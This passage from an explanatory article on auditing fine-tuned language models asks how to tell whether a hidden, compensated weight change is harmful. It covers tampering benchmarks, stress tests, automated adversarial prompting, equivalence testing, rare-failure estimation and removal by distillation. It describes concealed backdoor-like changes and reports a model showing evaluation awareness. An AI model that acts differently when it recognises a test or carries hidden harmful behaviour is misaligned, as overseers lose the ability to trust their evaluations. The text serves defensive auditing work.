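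Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show in *TAMPERBENCH* why the controls are needed. They built a standard set of nine tampering tests and ran it on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant and more useful to the person asking. Even fine-tuning on passages from books made ordinary models more harmful, with little loss of ability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.35 on average after such training. An auditor who tested only the fine-tuned model might mistake this kind of increase in harmfulness for a hidden change being exposed.

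Low ability can make a model look either more dangerous or more resistant to tampering than it is. When Hossain and colleagues looked for the most harmful result regardless of how much ability the model lost, one kind of fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%. The model complied with more harmful requests but was probably much less capable of helping with them. The smallest Qwen base model seemed to resist tampering better than the 8-billion-parameter one because its score was lower, 0.76 compared with 0.84. But it refused almost as rarely, and its score was lower because its answers were less useful.

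For their main results, they therefore discarded any run that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10%. An auditor can set a similar limit and should report refusals separately from answer quality.

For eight of the nine tests, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings on each model and reported the most harmful result. If an auditor does this for the fine-tuned model, each control needs 40 tries too. Suppose the settings make no difference and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of 40 scores will still be about 0.04 above the average, so a control tested only once would look safer by that amount.

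TamperBench also uses much stronger attacks than an auditor needs here. Its worst result was above 0.74 for every model, including those with special defences. This helps in assessing the danger of releasing weights, but if a stress makes the base model comply with nearly everything, a hidden change can't make the fine-tuned model much worse, so a difference is easier to see under milder stresses.

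### Automated adversarial prompting

An automated search can find prompts that nobody would think to write. It should reward prompts on which the fine-tuned model behaves worse than the restored version, not compliance alone. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a related approach, in which an AI agent writes its own prompts to find differences between two models and then checks those differences. Unlike a fixed list of prompts, the agent can follow up on a suspicious answer.

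The automated search comes last because it can take the most compute. Che and colleagues ran searches that took between 630 and 25,600 forward passes (single runs of the model over a text), while pruning took 224. Their fine-tuning runs lasted up to 50 steps, so four datasets with three repeats each would take at most 600 steps per version of the model. A training step takes more compute than a forward pass, and text length varies, so the smallest searches may take less compute than a full set of fine-tuning runs. If the model will stay on the developer's computers with frozen weights, the auditor should run the search earlier, because users can change only the prompt.

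### The sequence

The table assumes that the auditor compares all three versions of the model at every step.

| Test, roughly from cheapest to most expensive | What it can reveal | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Broad unfamiliar text, with output differences measured and amplified | Imperfect cancellation, and subjects worth testing | Exact cancellation on the text used, and failures in other languages, formats or subjects |
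| Prompts with cues from the fine-tuning data | Misbehaviour tied to the training context | Cues that nobody guessed, and combinations nobody tried |
| Quantization and light pruning | Cancellation that depends on small or fragile weight changes | Other formats, and further training |
| Weakening the compensator by degrees | How much of the compensator the model can lose before the shift exceeds the tolerance | Compensators that the auditor missed, and inputs that the test did not include |
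| Short fine-tuning on several harmless datasets | Cancellation that ordinary later training disturbs | Longer training, other data, and deliberate attempts to bring the behaviour out |
| Automated adversarial prompting | Rare inputs on which the cancellation fails | Prompts that the search did not reach, and later changes to the weights |

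## How much evidence is enough to call the change harmless?

When stress tests show no difference, the hidden change may do nothing, or the auditor may have run too few tests to see what it does. Almost any two models look the same on ten prompts, so "we found no difference" is a weak claim. The auditor can make a stronger claim by showing that any difference is smaller than a stated margin, but this takes more data.

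### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that two models behave alike and checks whether the data contradict this. A small test rarely detects a difference even when there is one, so testing less makes the change more likely to look harmless. An equivalence test assumes instead that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and the auditor has to rule that out. In the standard version, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that the whole interval lies inside the margin.

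Suppose an auditor gives the fine-tuned and restored versions the same 1,000 dangerous requests. The fine-tuned version complies with 12 that the restored version refuses, and the restored version complies with 10 that the fine-tuned version refuses. The net difference is 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.57 to +0.97. The change passes with a margin of 1 point and fails with a margin of 0.5, but a significance test would report "no difference" in both cases.

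Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of test items:

items needed ≈ 6.2 × d / m²

Here m is the margin and d is the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Singh says this formula gives enough items for two equally accurate models to have an 80% chance of passing, but the chance is about 60%, because the interval can cross the margin at either end and the formula leaves a 20% chance of failure at each. An 80% chance takes about 8.6 × d / m² items, so halving the margin quadruples the number. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the median d was 12%. With that d and a margin of 2 percentage points, Singh's formula gives about 1,855 items and the corrected one about 2,570.

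The margin applies only to the net difference, which can be small even when many responses change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. An auditor should therefore set a separate limit on the number of requests that only the fine-tuned model complies with. There were 12 such requests in the example above, and 12 in 1,000 is consistent with a true rate as high as 1.9%.

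The auditor should also set the margin and the grading method before seeing any results. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had a margin declared in advance. In a separate check, changing how the software extracted final answers from the same output raised one model's maths score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### The rule of three

For severe failures that the base model almost never produces, an auditor hopes to see none at all. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that the data leave plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

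(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million conversations. One failure in 3,000 trials raises that limit to about 0.16%. By the same calculation, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that certifying a one-in-a-billion failure rate would take about three billion clean runs. A proof that covered 99% of inputs would reduce that to 30 million, all drawn from the remaining 1%, but nobody has such proofs for full-sized language models.

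How much a clean result should change an auditor's mind depends on how common the failure would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known safety benchmark, that finds no failures. That result lowers the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14, but it lowers the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 23%.

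A test that separates safe models from unsafe ones provides far more evidence than extra prompts. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, a testing campaign exposes an unsafe model 90% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. One campaign that finds no problem is then as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. This is a good reason to run stress tests, but nobody seems to have measured how often they expose a compensated change, so an auditor can't yet calculate how much evidence a clean result provides.

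The trials also have to be independent. Thirty answers to each of 100 prompts don't count as 3,000 independent conversations, and neither do 3,000 paraphrases of one request. For an agent, each trial has to be a complete task. Even then, according to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), trials without failures establish a limit on total harm only if the auditor also has a model of how much harm failures cause.

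### Inputs like those sampled

The rule of three covers only inputs from the same source as the test prompts. Suppose the toy model always fails when someone asks about medicines in Welsh, and one conversation in 10,000 is such a request. A sample of 3,000 conversations has a 74% chance of containing none of them. The 0.1% limit would be correct, since the overall failure rate is 0.01%, but the model would fail everyone who asks about medicines in Welsh.

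Models that recognise tests weaken the sampling assumption further. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 shows significant rates of awareness that it is being evaluated, which it doesn't always put into words. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, all 3,000 clean trials have the same cause and may reveal little about ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Replaying real conversations makes a test harder to recognise, but an auditor can't be sure that the model hasn't recognised it.

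### Estimating rarer failures

Several methods try to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary sampling. Most use importance sampling, which draws from a source where failures are common and corrects for the bias. If the biased source is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular failure, that failure counts as a thousandth of a failure.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often random inputs make a model choose a particular next token. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling was the most accurate. Another approach, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates into its tail, also beat ordinary sampling. But the models had at most four layers, and the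 inputs were artificial strings of independently chosen tokens.

Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods on the same small models without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. An estimate of zero from such a search isn't evidence that a failure is impossible. Extrapolation tended to give estimates that were too high, which is the safer error for an auditor.

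Other work uses full-sized models but fixes the prompt and estimates how often the answer is harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request. They then sampled from a version of the model that they had steered away from refusing, and corrected for the difference between the two versions. This method could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Harmless-looking rewordings could change a request's rate by orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another.

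The unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the real model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that otherwise the sample contains many failures but few of the kinds that matter, and the estimate becomes unreliable. A version steered away from refusal may not reproduce failures caused by a hidden change. An auditor who has found the compensator could instead weaken it in a copy of the model and sample from that copy, though this is untested.

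*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an unsafe version. The method pauses the model partway through its answers, copies the partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and drops some of the others. It adjusts each answer's weight so that the final estimate is correct on average. Like Angell and colleagues' method, it starts from a given prompt, so it can't detect a failure on a Welsh question unless someone supplies that question.

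Forecasting from a sample of prompts comes closer to what an auditor needs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful output, then studied how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

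Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, not of all harmful answers. The method also assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Even if they do, a trained offset could break the pattern the forecast relies on, because a model's answers to English questions may not show how it behaves in Welsh.

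### Does an internal difference matter if behaviour is the same?

Some researchers would judge a change by the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning changes many components, and most of the changes may be inert. If an auditor tests 1,000 harmless changes at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will look suspicious by chance. Following up on all of them takes time away from testing the model's behaviour.

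Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this view in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and compared two ways of describing the differences. In the first, a language model read the answers and summarised the differences. The second used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into interpretable features. The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts. In a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both found the harmful advice, but only the first detected that answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

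However, the autoencoder in this experiment analysed the activations of a third model reading the answers, not the internals of the two models under comparison, so the result doesn't show that internal diffing is unnecessary. Both methods also missed a hidden assumption that the user is female, which fine-tuning had given another model. That model almost never expressed the assumption in its answers to the 1,000 prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it, and they don't consider either method ready to serve as an audit by itself.

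The opposing view is that clean behaviour is weak evidence if the weights will change again. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with a small model trained on English and Korean and a second model trained only on English. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

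A new network with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's advantage therefore came from something that remained in its weights but did not show in its outputs. Like the unlearning experiments, this is weaker evidence about a behaviour that fine-tuning has only just introduced. Another limitation is that the later training used Korean itself rather than unrelated text.

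Which side is right depends on whether the weights may change. If they are fixed, only behaviour can cause harm, and internal differences matter because they help the auditor choose which inputs to test. If the weights may change, the auditor also has to test how the model behaves after they change.

### Verdicts for different situations

The easiest case is a model with fixed weights and a known group of users. The auditor can sample real conversations, run an equivalence test for common behaviours, and use the rule of three for severe ones. The number of clean trials follows from how many failures the developer would accept:

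clean trials needed = 3 × expected conversations / acceptable failures

Suppose a hospital's assistant handles 20,000 conversations a month and the hospital would accept an average of two failures a month. It needs 30,000 trials without a failure. If it would accept an average of one failure over the model's whole period of use, it would need three times as many trials as there will ever be conversations. Sampling alone is therefore rarely enough for the worst failures. The auditor should add prompts that separate the features read by the changed component from those read by the compensator, such as medical questions in other languages. New users, languages, tools or system prompts are reasons to test again, even if the weights stay the same. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the riskiest prompts while the model is in use.

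When some users are hostile, an average failure rate no longer limits the risk, because an attacker who finds one prompt that works can send it a thousand times. An attacker can also keep retrying a prompt that seldom works. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 tries. The auditor therefore needs to run the automated search for bad prompts and sample several answers to each one.

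The auditor can test the search by planting failures, weakening the compensator in copies of the model, and measuring how many the search finds. If it finds nine out of ten, then finding none in the real model is evidence that the model has no similar failures. The verdict should state how long the search ran and what it could find. A new jailbreak technique is a reason to repeat the search.

If other people may fine-tune or compress the model, the auditor can clear the change only for a stated list of modifications, such as particular 4-bit formats and up to 1,000 steps of training on certain kinds of data. The auditor should apply each modification to both the fine-tuned version and the restored version, and the difference between the two should stay within the margin. The auditor can't promise in general that recovery will be slow, because models with the same outputs can relearn at very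 different speeds.

Each trial here is a whole training run, not a single prompt. Three clean runs leave open the possibility that up to 63% of similar runs would expose the change. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/n is accurate only for larger n.) Bringing that limit below 10% takes 29 clean runs, each with different data or settings. A developer who keeps the weights private can do fewer runs up front by testing again after every update. Once the weights are public, the developer can warn users about a problem found later but can't recall the model, so the evidence has to exist before release.

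### Removing the change instead

Removing the change may sometimes take less work than proving it harmless. If one component and one compensator account for it, the developer can reset both to their base values and ship the restored version. This needs almost no training, but it may remove something that fine-tuning was meant to add. If the compensator is an offset spread over thousands of neurons, resetting it could undo most of the fine-tuning. The restored version also needs its own tests, including an equivalence test on the task the model was fine-tuned for.

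Distilling the fine-tuned model into a fresh network is more thorough. Where +2 and −2 cancel, the outputs show neither, so training doesn't push the new network to learn the pair. Lee and colleagues removed an ability from models, then distilled them into networks with random starting weights. The new networks relearned the ability much more slowly than the originals, in some cases almost as slowly as models trained without the relevant data.

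Training a new network takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the old one. They shrank its weights, added random noise, and trained it to recover its earlier behaviour. More damage gave more resistance to relearning but took more training to repair. With the most damage, the repaired model matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing. On Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, a milder version of the method lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained it too briefly, on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data.

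Distillation makes most sense when a developer already plans to distil a model into one that is cheaper to run. It can still copy a failure if the training text includes inputs where the cancellation fails. In the toy example, a few Welsh questions about painkillers would be enough to teach the new network the unsafe answer. Leaving them out doesn't guarantee a safe answer, since the network has to generalise from other text. Because distillation replaces every weight, the auditor can no longer rely on a component-by-component comparison with the base model and has to test the new model from scratch.
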